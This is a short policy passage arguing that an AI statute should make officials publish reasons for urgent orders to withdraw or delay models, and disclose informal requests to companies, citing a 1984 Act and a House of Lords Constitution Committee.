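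Published reasons make it easier to notice if officials are accepting weaker grounds from one order to the next. Under the 1984 Act, a minister only had to declare that, in their opinion, the matter was urgent. The House of Lords Constitution Committee wanted ministers to explain why each measure could not wait, and said that poor planning was no excuse. An AI statute should require officials to publish the same explanation within a few days, with sensitive details removed. It should also require them to publish any informal request to withdraw or delay a model. Otherwise they could avoid giving reasons by asking a company to cooperate instead of issuing an order.
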